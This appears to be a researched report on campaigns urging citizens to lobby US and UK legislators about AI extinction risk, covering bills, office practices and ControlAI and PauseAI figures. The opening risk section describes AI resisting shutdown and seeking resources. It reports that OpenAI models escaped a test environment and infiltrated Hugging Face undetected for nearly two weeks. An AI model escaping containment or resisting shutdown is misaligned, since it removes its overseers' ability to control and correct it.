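# Getting ordinary citizens to contact legislators about existential risk from AI

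## What citizens are being asked to do, and where the issue stands

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or permanently takes control away from humanity. Since 2023, several campaign groups, including ControlAI and PauseAI, have asked people with no expertise in the subject to raise it with the politicians who represent them. These are a member of the House of Representatives and two senators in the United States, and one Member of Parliament (MP) in the United Kingdom. Influencing legislators through their constituents, the people who live in the area they represent, rather than through paid lobbyists or experts is usually called grassroots lobbying. Each campaign has an "ask", the specific thing it requests of the supporter (send this email) or of the legislator (back this bill).

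### The risk, and the case for legislation

The worry centres on superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Nobody has built it yet, though several large companies are trying to.

The argument that AI is dangerous runs roughly as follows. Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it on enormous amounts of data and then test it, so they know how it behaves in the tests but have to guess how it will behave in other situations. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on and has more computing power, money and access, which could lead it to resist shutdown and seek those resources. Engineers notice and fix this tendency in a weak system, but if a system plans better than the people supervising it, they might not notice in time or get a second attempt. People who reject the argument usually doubt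 that such capable systems are near, that training will instil the tendency, or that supervisors with their own AI tools would fall so far behind.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, The Straits Times reported in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. More than 1,000 AI agents took part and OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The breach is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluation prompted the models to look for ways to break into things, so the breach is weaker evidence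 that AI systems form hostile aims unprompted.

Some prominent people in AI have estimated the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom many consider a founder of the field, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. Sanders cited that figure in a Senate speech, which Hindustan Times covered in *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), though that phrase covers more than extinction. Both estimates are judgments that nobody can check against a track record.

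Campaigners ask citizens to contact legislators rather than the companies mostly because a company that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump, but it is voluntary, and campaigners want rules that bind everyone at once. Their opponents apply the same competitive reasoning to countries. House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that if Congress rushes to regulate, America will lose the race to China.

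### What an office does with a message

The easiest kind of constituent contact is the form message, a text that the campaign supplies and the constituent sends with little or no change. The constituent types in a name and address, the campaign's software looks up the legislator, and the message arrives alongside hundreds of identical ones. Congressional offices use database software to group the matching texts. A junior aide, usually a "legislative correspondent", assigns the whole batch an issue code and a position, and the office sends everyone in it the same pre-approved reply. The member usually sees the messages as a count, in a regular report, of constituents for and against the bill.

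A personal email arrives by the same route but doesn't match other messages, so somebody has to read it to code it. The constituent may well get the same stock letter on AI in reply. But if the email contains something unusual, such as information from someone who works in the field, the legislative correspondent can pass it to the legislative assistant, the aide who covers technology and advises the member on votes.

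Interns and other junior staff answer the phones. They take down the caller's name, town and position on the issue, and add the call to the tally, but seldom discuss the merits. The whole office can hear a sudden rush of calls, unlike a rush of emails. Paper letters to Washington arrive late because they have gone through off-site screening since the anthrax attacks of 2001, and staff log them much as they log emails. A letter to the member's local office avoids most of the delay.

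A meeting takes more effort on both sides. A constituent or small group asks for a slot in Washington, at the local office or by video, and typically gets up to half an hour with an aide rather than the member. The aide can ask questions, and the visitors can make their request, hear an answer and leave with the name of someone to write to. The aide may then brief the member or write a note. Practices vary because each of the 535 voting members of Congress runs their office more or less as they please, and some offices count messages from constituents far more carefully than others.

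A British MP's office is smaller than a congressional office and does less counting of messages. Its few staff spend much of their time helping constituents with housing, benefits or immigration problems. By convention MPs act only for their own constituents, so if an email has no postal address, the office may just reply asking for one. Identical emails tend to get a standard reply, often close to the party's line. If an email or letter is personal, the MP may forward the concern to the responsible minister and send the department's answer to the constituent. Phone calls matter less than in Washington, since staff often ask callers to put their point in writing.

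MPs also hold surgeries, regular sessions where constituents can meet them in person. An MP has about 70,000 voters, while a member of the US House represents about 760,000 people. So a British supporter who wants to meet their legislator has a decent chance of doing so, while an American will more often meet an aide.

### How many people contact officials

Most people do none of this in a given year, though estimates vary with the wording of the question. The Pew Research Center found in 2018 that a little under a quarter of American adults had contacted an elected official in the previous year. The Census Bureau's surveys of civic engagement, which cover contacting or visiting a public official to express an opinion, have produced lower figures of around one in ten adults, which is still more than 25 million people a year. These figures include every subject and every level of government,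 so the share who contact legislators about AI is far smaller.

People with more education and income are much more likely to contact officials, and older adults do so more than the young. The classic study, *Voice and Equality* (1995), by the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, found that about half of the people in the richest households (above $75,000 a year, in dollars of around 1990) had contacted an official in the past year, against about a quarter of those in the poorest (below $15,000). Email has since made contact much easier, which might have narrowed these gaps but does not seem to have closed them. A campaign that takes whoever volunteers will probably attract mainly older graduates.

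### The politics up to early December 2026

Two of the bills that a constituent could have named in the autumn of 2026 bear most directly on loss of control. The more modest is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. The bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines would run to $2 million a day, or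 $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. ControlAI supports the bill but says the risk of extinction from superintelligence requires further measures.

Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Lieu's office gave the breach as a reason for the bill. But Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to third parties, whereas the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The timing may explain this mismatch, since the draft on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a timestamp of 13 July, about a week before the disclosure.

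Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want much more. On 3 September they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. This made Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Five days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he had quit. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote on X, and he meant within the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Amodei then urged companies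 to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. One senior Democratic committee member was also unpersuaded by Coxon, and told Solender that people who arrive with such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Citizens who plan to open a meeting by talking about human extinction might want to consider that risk.

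Sanders introduced the Senate version of the ban, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both bills would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the pause in the House bill would generally apply to systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the department's secretary would adjust each year. During the pause, companies could not train or modify those systems, or deploy unreleased ones. People who recklessly breached certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

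The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed between the early September summary and the House bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under the House bill, a system must surpass human abilities across most fields or be able to take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. But the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This provision could cover many more systems than the ban on superintelligence itself.

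*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Groups worried about AI do not all support the same measures. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that had backed the Kill Switch Act, praised the bill's sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, saying it preferred something more measured.

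Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the count at no fewer than 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. The result changes who sets the agenda more than it changes what can become law. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which at full attendance would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Constituents with Republican legislators therefore still have reason to write to them.

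The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Its sponsors then have to reintroduce it under a new number, and campaigns have to rewrite their form messages. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the deadline. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans hope to use the same weeks to pass their own bill from the summer, which would fund a federal centre for AI standards at $100 million a year. According to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI is a national emergency, and he will try again with his ban in January.

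Three bills now propose something between a kill switch and a ban: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explained in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. They judged SAFE the strongest because government evaluators would work inside the companies and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow. SAFE is also the only one with a Republican backer, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

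More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Asking a legislator to join is a much smaller request than asking them to vote for a ban. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

People who want Congress or Parliament to act on existential risk from AI disagree about what part the public should play. Some would ask as many people as possible to spend a few minutes contacting their legislators, because they think offices notice volume. Others would put the same effort into training fewer people to meet their legislators, keep going back and recruit others. A third group would start with harms closer to people's lives, such as lost jobs, data centres or damage to children, and bring up extinction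 later, if at all. A fourth would leave the public out and rely on experts who brief legislators in private.

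## The case for asking many people for a few minutes

People who want as many constituents as possible to contact their legislators usually argue that most of the public already supports limiting AI, and that most legislators have never heard a voter raise the risk of extinction. If both are true, campaigners mainly need to help voters tell legislators what they already think, and software can cut the work to a few minutes per voter. ControlAI, a British nonprofit founded in 2023 that now also works in the United States, Canada and Germany, has made this argument most fully and published the most figures.

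### Why ControlAI thinks awareness is the obstacle

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, written for donors in April 2026, the organisation's leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, call for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). A government pursuing a ban would have to accept slower progress in AI, give up some economic and military advantage, and perhaps put expensive pressure on countries that refused to join. They argue that officials won't accept all this at the request of one small faction, and would have to hear the same worry from colleagues, journalists, relatives, legislators and voters. They add that the worry would have to be about extinction in particular, because people who only vaguely dislike AI will settle for half measures.

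They think this hasn't happened because hardly anyone has been blunt with the public or with politicians. ControlAI's staff have held over 300 meetings with lawmakers, and in most of them, nobody had explained extinction risk to the lawmaker before. Gabriel Alfour, in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), describes the work as a pipeline: get people's attention, inform them, persuade them to care, and get them to act. He thinks other groups worry far too much about the third step, which he calls "literally the easiest".

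Miotti and colleagues also expect weaker opposition than most campaigns face, because almost nobody wants to die. They put spending on abortion campaigns in 2024 at roughly $400 million, and on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure about gig workers, at roughly $220 million. Each side in such campaigns has to match the other's spending, and ControlAI hopes to manage with less. It estimates its chance of securing a ban at about 10 percent with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30 percent with $500 million, and says these numbers come mostly from gut feeling.

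I think they underrate the opposition. People can oppose a ban without defending extinction, by arguing that the danger is remote or that China will build the technology anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with Trump already accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress. Miotti has replied in a forum discussion that his estimate allows for heavier lobbying by the companies.

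In this plan, legislators learn from constituents' messages that voters care, and ControlAI learns which of its supporters will act, so that it can ask them for more help.

### Do the public and legislators fit the description?

The claim about public opinion holds up well if it means only that people express support when polled. Most Americans tell pollsters they support government rules for AI. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in early 2025, about 60 percent of British adults said they would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans.

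But people can favour a ban and still rarely think about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. ControlAI would answer that people rank it low because they have barely heard of it. That may be partly right, and it is why the organisation spends so much on advertising. A commenter on Alfour's post raised a harder objection, arguing that attention and information might be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but a law that stops companies making a lot of money needs people who really believe the argument. The commenter had politicians in mind, but the same could apply to voters who send a message somebody else wrote.

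"Most politicians don't know that AI poses an extinction risk", according to ControlAI's *How You Can Help*, the page that leads supporters to its contact tool. That claim was stronger at the start of 2026 than it is now, at least in Washington, because Coxon's resignation made many members of Congress aware of the risk. One policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* thought most politicians had just heard from an AI researcher for the first time. A constituent who writes to Congress today is therefore less likely to be the first to tell the office about the risk. But they can still tell the office that a voter in the district cares and wants a particular bill, which it doesn't learn from researchers.

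### What the tools ask people to do

Visitors to ControlAI's tool select a location and choose between an email, a letter and a phone call. They enter a postcode or zip code, and the tool looks up their representatives and shows a drafted message, which they can edit before sending. ControlAI says this takes one to three minutes. That seems realistic for people who send the draft unchanged, as a form message, but those who rewrite it in their own words will need longer.

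The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against unsafe AI development, has a similar form for people in the United States. According to the institute's *Contact your Legislators*, visitors enter their details, and the software finds their House member and both senators and drafts a message. Visitors can edit the message before clicking "Send" to deliver it to all three. The institute forwards any replies to the visitor's email address.

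The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, gives people more choices in *Reach Your Officials About AI*. Visitors pick which offices to contact, including state legislators if they give a home address, and then tick the issues that matter most to them. The software adapts the email to those issues, and visitors can preview and edit it before sending. Letting people choose issues should make the emails less alike, but it also means that any total the centre published would mix messages about extinction with messages about other things.

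Phone calls take more nerve than emails but hardly more time. The website 5 Calls gives callers phone numbers and scripts on many political subjects, and in September 2026 ControlAI contributed the text for its page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. The script is about 70 words, so a caller could read it aloud in half a minute. It includes a request that the legislator cosponsor H.R. 9917 and a reminder to leave a full street address on voicemail so that the office will tally the call. The script mentions AI outpacing human understanding and companies regaining control in an emergency, but not extinction, which makes it milder than ControlAI's usual message.

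Groups from outside AI safety have started to offer similar forms. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, includes a letter supporting the Sanders and Casar bill. The letter contains both a warning that AI could destroy humanity and a complaint about dirty data centres. ControlAI would not write that letter, because it tries to keep other harms out of its campaign and doesn't support a moratorium on data centres. A legislator's office might well log both groups' letters under the same code.

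All of these are requests for a single action. MicroCommit, which ControlAI also provides, asks people for five minutes every week. Someone who signs up gets a small task chosen to be useful at that moment, so they don't have to follow the news or work out what to do. ControlAI can also use MicroCommit to advertise bigger commitments. The MicroCommit site has the sign-up page for ControlAI's local volunteer groups, whose members meet their representatives in person.

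### How many people have used them

Readers can easily misread ControlAI's totals if they confuse messages, senders and sittings. A message is one communication to one office. A sender is a person, who may send many messages. A sitting is one occasion when a sender uses the tool, and it can produce several messages.

According to a summary of ControlAI's annual report (ControlAI, 2026), over 30,000 people in the United States and Britain sent over 160,000 messages through the tools between December 2024 and January 2026. An undated page on ControlAI's American work gives a figure of over 195,000. By April 2026 the total was over 200,000, while the number of senders was still given as "over 30k".

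The average supporter could easily have used the tool only once or twice in more than a year. The first pair of figures works out to about five messages per sender, but an American has three legislators in Congress and can write to all of them in one sitting. If every sitting produced three messages, the 160,000 messages came from about 53,000 sittings, or fewer than two per sender. On the same assumption, the April figures give a little over two. Some people will have written to only one office at a time, which would make the number of sittings higher.

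The average could also hide two very different groups. Suppose 25,000 of the 30,000 senders used the tool once, wrote to three offices and never returned. They would account for 75,000 messages, and the other 5,000 senders would have sent 17 each, or about six sittings' worth. This fits the published totals just as well as a campaign in which everybody came back once, but the organisers would have a small core of regulars and a large number of people who had lost interest.

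In April Miotti and colleagues also gave figures for larger commitments, which fall away steeply:

| What people have done | Number | Share of mailing list |
|---|---|---|
| Joined ControlAI's mailing list | 180,000 | 100% |
| Contacted a lawmaker at least once | over 30,000 | about 17% |
| Said they would give five minutes a week | about 2,000 | about 1% |
| Come to a pilot event in person | dozens | under 0.1% |

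I calculated the shares myself, assuming that everyone who acted is on the list. The last row is a little unfair to ControlAI, because the group had held only a few pilot events and most subscribers probably didn't live near one.

One in six is a respectable share for people who mostly joined by clicking on something online, but the rate for any single request is much lower. When ControlAI emails its subscribers asking them to contact a lawmaker, around 2 percent do. These subscribers had already heard about extinction risk and cared enough to sign up, so lack of awareness can't explain why the rest don't act. Miotti and colleagues recognise that getting people who know about the risk to act is also a problem, but they treat it as smaller than raising awareness. I doubt that it is smaller, given their own 2 percent figure.

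If 2 percent of the 180,000 people on the list respond, one email would prompt 3,600 people to act. About a quarter of the list is in Britain, so that would be perhaps 2,700 Americans, or about six for each member of the House, and 900 Britons, or one or two for each MP. ControlAI thinks that with $50 million a year it could build a base of two million supporters within a year. At the same rate, an email to all of them would prompt 40,000 people to act. If they were all American and evenly spread, that would be about 90 per House district. ControlAI would rather concentrate on selected states. If all its supporters were in the seven swing states of the 2024 presidential election, which have 79 districts, about 500 people would act in each district. The rate might fall as the list grows, though ControlAI is confident it won't fall tenfold.

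British supporters seem to have done less than American ones. In a 2026 evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author reported that the mailing list had over 200,000 subscribers, about 25 percent of them in Britain, and that British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails. That is about one email for every five British subscribers. The roughly 150,000 Americans on the list would account for nearly all the other messages, which is more than one each. Only part of the gap is explained by Americans having more legislators to write to. British emailing also grew mainly in the second half of 2025, so it may have had less time to build up.

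The same evaluation includes a British precedent that supports mass contact. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, which got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs in favour of a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months later, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. Even if each of ControlAI's British emails came from a different person, that would be about a twentieth as many people as wrote for the Big Ask. Friends of the Earth also had well over 100 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and most people already accepted that climate change was real.

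If each of those 53,000 sittings took three minutes, the senders together gave about 2,700 hours between December 2024 and January 2026. The 2,000 people who offered five minutes a week would give about 8,700 hours in a year if they all kept their promise. A small group can therefore give more time than a large one, as long as its members keep coming back. ControlAI's totals do not include how many people do.

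### What the totals leave out

The most important missing figures are on repeat use. Messages rose by about 40,000 between the January and April counts while the rounded number of senders stayed the same. Earlier senders may have come back, or ControlAI may not have updated the number of senders. The number of people who used the tool in two different months, or who were still using it six months after their first message, would settle this. So would the number of MicroCommit members who finished last week's task, since many people who promise to give five minutes a week don't do it.

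The April count also came three months before the Hugging Face breach and five months before Coxon resigned, so it doesn't include anyone who wrote because of the alarm that summer and autumn.

It would also help to know how each sender found the campaign. By April, ControlAI's advertising and other content had about 200 million views, counting repeat views by the same person, or about 1,100 views for every subscriber. It also pays popular video makers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one paid YouTube collaboration got 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow got 1.8 million, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 in total. Other groups are training more such creators. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the first Frame Fellowship produced over 260 pieces of content in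 eight weeks, with an estimated seven million views, and that 60 percent of the fellows then got funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute.

People who came through an advert may behave differently from people who sought the campaign out. ControlAI's growth plan is based on a working figure of $16 million for advertising, or about $9 for each new subscriber. If one in six of them eventually wrote to a legislator, as on the present list, each new sender would cost about $50, which is cheap by the standards of American politics. But the plan depends on new audiences signing up about as readily as the existing ones did, and the keenest people have probably signed up already.

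The totals also don't separate newcomers from people who already worked on AI safety or followed it closely. The field probably employs only a few thousand people, so most of the 30,000 senders must come from outside it. But if a few thousand repeat senders sent half of the messages, many of them could be insiders, and ControlAI would have learned less than it seems about what ordinary citizens will do. Adding a question to the form about how the sender first heard about the risk would help a lot in telling the two groups apart.

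Finally, nobody independent seems to have checked the counts. The evaluation by lgonza and a co-author relied on ControlAI's annual report, its website and conversations with its staff. Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, which they disclose as a potential conflict of interest. Their evaluation also dealt mainly with ControlAI's private briefings of politicians. I have no particular reason to doubt the totals, and they are consistent with each other, since 195,000 American messages and 10,000 British ones would make just over 200,000. But a tool counts the messages people submit, and a congressional office may filter out or fail to match some of those it receives.

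Public counts exist elsewhere, but they are small. Resistbot, a service that turns text messages into letters to officials, shows how many people have signed each letter. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's announcement, a user called Courtney wrote one asking senators to cosponsor the superintelligence ban. By the middle of the month the letter, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, had 645 signatures. It had no advertising budget, so its count is a poor guide to how many people a funded campaign could have reached that week.

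## The case for training fewer people to meet their legislators

ControlAI expects a small share of the people who send its emails to go on to meet their legislators. Other campaigners, including the American nonprofit PauseAI US and PauseAI UK, focus on meetings because they think a legislator's office learns more from a few constituents who arrive prepared, and come back, than from thousands of form messages. Both PauseAI groups want governments to agree to a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. They also run email tools, so they differ from ControlAI mostly in where they put their effort.

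### Why a visit might count for more

The main argument is that meeting a legislator takes more effort than sending a form message, and so shows more commitment. An aide can infer from a form message only that somebody agreed with it for a minute or two. A constituent who books a meeting weeks ahead, takes time off work and answers questions for half an hour obviously cares more, and is more likely to remember at the next election how the member responded. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, urges readers to visit their representatives for this reason, and says representatives take "personal, effortful contact" very seriously. This is a campaigner's advice, and the field experiments on whether contact changes votes are better evidence.

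Chatbots have made the argument stronger. A personal email used to show effort because the constituent had to write it, but now a chatbot can write one in seconds. According to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), a caseworker for a Labour MP told the Guardian that half the emails her office receives involve AI, and that they are denser and harder to unpick. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) describes Parliament as suffering from "agentic flooding", a surge of demand from the public that AI makes possible. Much of this is probably casework and complaints rather than campaign email, but it leaves staff with less time for each message. They also can no longer judge a constituent's effort from an email, as they still can when someone visits in person.

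Meetings also let constituents find out what the legislator thinks. If an aide says the legislator worries about losing a race with China, the constituent can answer, or return later with a better answer. Aides may also be glad to know somebody who sends a short, reliable summary whenever AI is in the news, since one aide may cover a dozen subjects. Both benefits depend on going back, so organisers tell volunteers to treat the first meeting as a beginning.

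### How PauseAI US trains people

PauseAI US recruits volunteers to lead local groups and trains them to run events, collect petitions and set up constituent meetings. *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* puts the commitment at five to ten hours a week, which is as much time as 60 to 120 people would give at five minutes a week each. But much of that time goes to running the group rather than contacting legislators.

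Newcomers can start with something less demanding than a meeting. The organisers of one *Grassroots action workshop* asked people to bring only a phone and to email and call their representatives together, with the calls going to voicemail. They wanted to make lobbying feel less intimidating.

Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, who used to work on state environmental campaigns, wrote PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* for people ready to book a meeting. He assumes his readers have never lobbied anyone. He tells them to request a meeting through the legislator's website, phone if they hear nothing for two weeks, and allow four to six weeks between the request and the meeting. While they wait, they should look up the legislator's committees and past statements about AI.

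His sample agenda gives five minutes to introductions, ten to the risk and a personal story about it, five to the ask, and ten to questions about the member's own views. The constituent sends a thank-you email right after the meeting, writes again after two weeks, and requests another meeting after a month or more if there is a reason to.

De Simone ranks a meeting with the Washington office, even by video, above one at the district office, because Washington staff handle policy. PauseAI US may since have changed its emphasis. A staff member, commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, said the group's top priority is now getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. Far more people can get to a district office, and the aide there can introduce them to the colleague in Washington who covers AI.

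By spring 2026, PauseAI US had counted 194 meetings with lawmakers, over 5,000 calls and emails, and over 50 local groups founded across 25 states. It was still giving the same figures in October. Most of the meetings were probably with aides, and they would cover at most a little over a third of Congress, or less if some offices had more than one. Some of the groups may have lapsed, since around the same time PauseAI US had only about 30, with a target of about 75 by the end of the year. The count of calls could be too low, because at one stage callers had to report them on a separate form.

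ControlAI's tools have produced about 40 times as many messages, and its staff have also held more meetings with legislators. But the staff can't speak to most of those legislators as constituents.

### The April conference in Washington

PauseAI US held PauseCon, its first national lobbying conference, in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. Volunteers came from as far away as Alaska, and De Simone arranged congressional meetings for at least 60 people. Local organisers shared their methods. One had talked to people queuing at a music festival, and another had pestered his representative's office for weeks until he persuaded the staff.

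A workshop taught volunteers to be polite and to talk frankly about extinction. The volunteers would ask each office to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development, and ask the member to acknowledge the risk in public. As a more moderate option, they could bring up the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. PauseAI also held a rally outside the Capitol on the Monday afternoon. It attracted little attention from passers-by but seems to have been good for morale.

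One volunteer from New Jersey met the staff of four members of Congress in two days. A fifth office had nobody free, so the group left with a contact for later. Veronica Escobar, a Texas Democrat, had planned to attend one meeting, but a vote held her up and she could only say hello. The aides asked sensible questions, such as how soon the danger might arrive and whether PauseAI talks to the AI companies. But aides are polite to almost everyone, and the volunteer found it hard to say how well the meetings had gone. The clearest gain was that other New Jersey volunteers got possible introductions to two more offices.

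This volunteer was not a typical constituent. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, and had helped with its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one meeting he explained the technology while De Simone handled the policy, which a group new to the subject could not have done.

### Pittsburgh and Oxford

Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, started the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026. He wants federal legislation and an international treaty, and argued in PublicSource, a local newsroom, that only a mass movement like the one for nuclear disarmament could change AI's course. His own method is much smaller and has taken him two to six hours a week. He asks local organisations to join the coalition, lists them on a simple website, and then meets congressional staff on the coalition's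 behalf.

Blair expected to need at least 15 member organisations before anyone would take him seriously. The local League of Women Voters and the musicians' union joined early, and then recruitment slowed. He went to his first meeting anyway and found that a small coalition was credible enough. The aide he met was already worried about extinction and had been urging the member of Congress to take it more seriously. The member kept replying that he needed to see it was a top priority for his constituents.

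When news of the Hugging Face breach came out in July, Blair sent the office good coverage of it. This led to a longer meeting with the office's legislative assistant for AI, who has welcomed his updates since. No bill or public statement has come of it yet. Blair thinks that with what he knows now, he could go from founding a coalition to a first meeting in about a month.

The member's reply supports both sides. It suggests that persuading an aide may not be enough, and that constituents can provide what else is needed. But a few local organisations can't show that extinction risk is a top priority across a whole congressional district. To be convinced of that, the member would presumably want to hear from many more constituents, and form messages are one way to arrange it.

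The British case began with a day in Parliament that PauseAI UK organised for 23 June 2026. The group asked supporters to meet their MPs about a new law that would make AI companies liable for damage their models cause. An online tool helped people email their MP to request a meeting. Anyone who got no reply could come and fill in a "green card", a slip constituents use to ask their MP to come out of the chamber and meet them.

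Michelle Hutchinson, who lives in Oxford, had never written to or met her MP, Anneliese Dodds, and found the idea daunting. PauseAI UK gave her a draft email, a policy briefing, directions to the right entrance and an idea of how these meetings usually go. Dodds saw her and two other constituents together. Hutchinson had expected ten minutes, but the meeting lasted 45. Dodds seemed sympathetic to guard rails on AI, though her worries often differed from Hutchinson's. She didn't commit to signing PauseAI UK's open letter to the Prime Minister, which she hadn't yet read, but said she wanted to follow up.

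Dodds was an unusually easy MP to approach about AI risk. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists her among more than 100 parliamentarians who back its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) records her speaking in a debate on AI safety in December 2025, six months before the meeting. PauseAI UK had proposed that debate and helped to organise it, and the MP who opened it thanked two of the group's members for their help (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A handful of organisers had therefore already helped to get AI safety debated in Parliament, which may matter more than one friendly meeting.

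Neither case provides much evidence about people who are new to the subject. Blair is a musician, but he knew the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of AI safety, and took advice from AI safety advocates in other cities. Hutchinson has spent years working for effective altruist organisations. Her case does show that someone can care a great deal about AI risk and still not contact their MP until another person makes it easy.

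### Mobilising and organising

The best-known research behind this approach is *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), by the political scientist Hahrie Han. Han studied why some local chapters get many more people to take part than other chapters of the same organisation. She used interviews and observation in two national associations in the United States, one of doctors and one of environmentalists, and within each she compared chapters with high and low engagement that were otherwise similar.

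Han distinguishes mobilising from organising. Mobilising means getting many people to take one action, usually a small one, so a good mobiliser makes each action quick and asks as many people as possible. Organising means training a smaller number of people to take on responsibility and recruit others over time. An organiser gets to know the volunteers, gives them work that other people depend on, and discusses with them how it went.

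The low-engagement chapters relied on mobilising alone, or on "lone wolves", experts who did most of the work themselves. The high-engagement chapters both mobilised people and developed leaders, who could then bring in many others for small actions. Han's findings therefore support the training that PauseAI US does, but they don't support giving up on form messages.

Her comparison can't fully separate the effect of a chapter's methods from the effect of its members. A chapter with keen members will find it easier to hand out responsibility, so some of the difference between chapters may have existed already. In field experiments that Han published in 2016, emails written to build a relationship with members made them more likely to act, which suggests that an organisation's methods do matter. But she measured how active people were, and an active chapter can still fail to persuade a legislator.

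Some of what PauseAI US does looks more like mobilising in Han's sense. De Simone booked the meetings at PauseCon, which probably meant more people came, but the New Jersey volunteer regretted having had so little practice booking them himself. Blair had to ring the district office on his own, and now has a contact there he can call again.

### Slow growth and a narrow base

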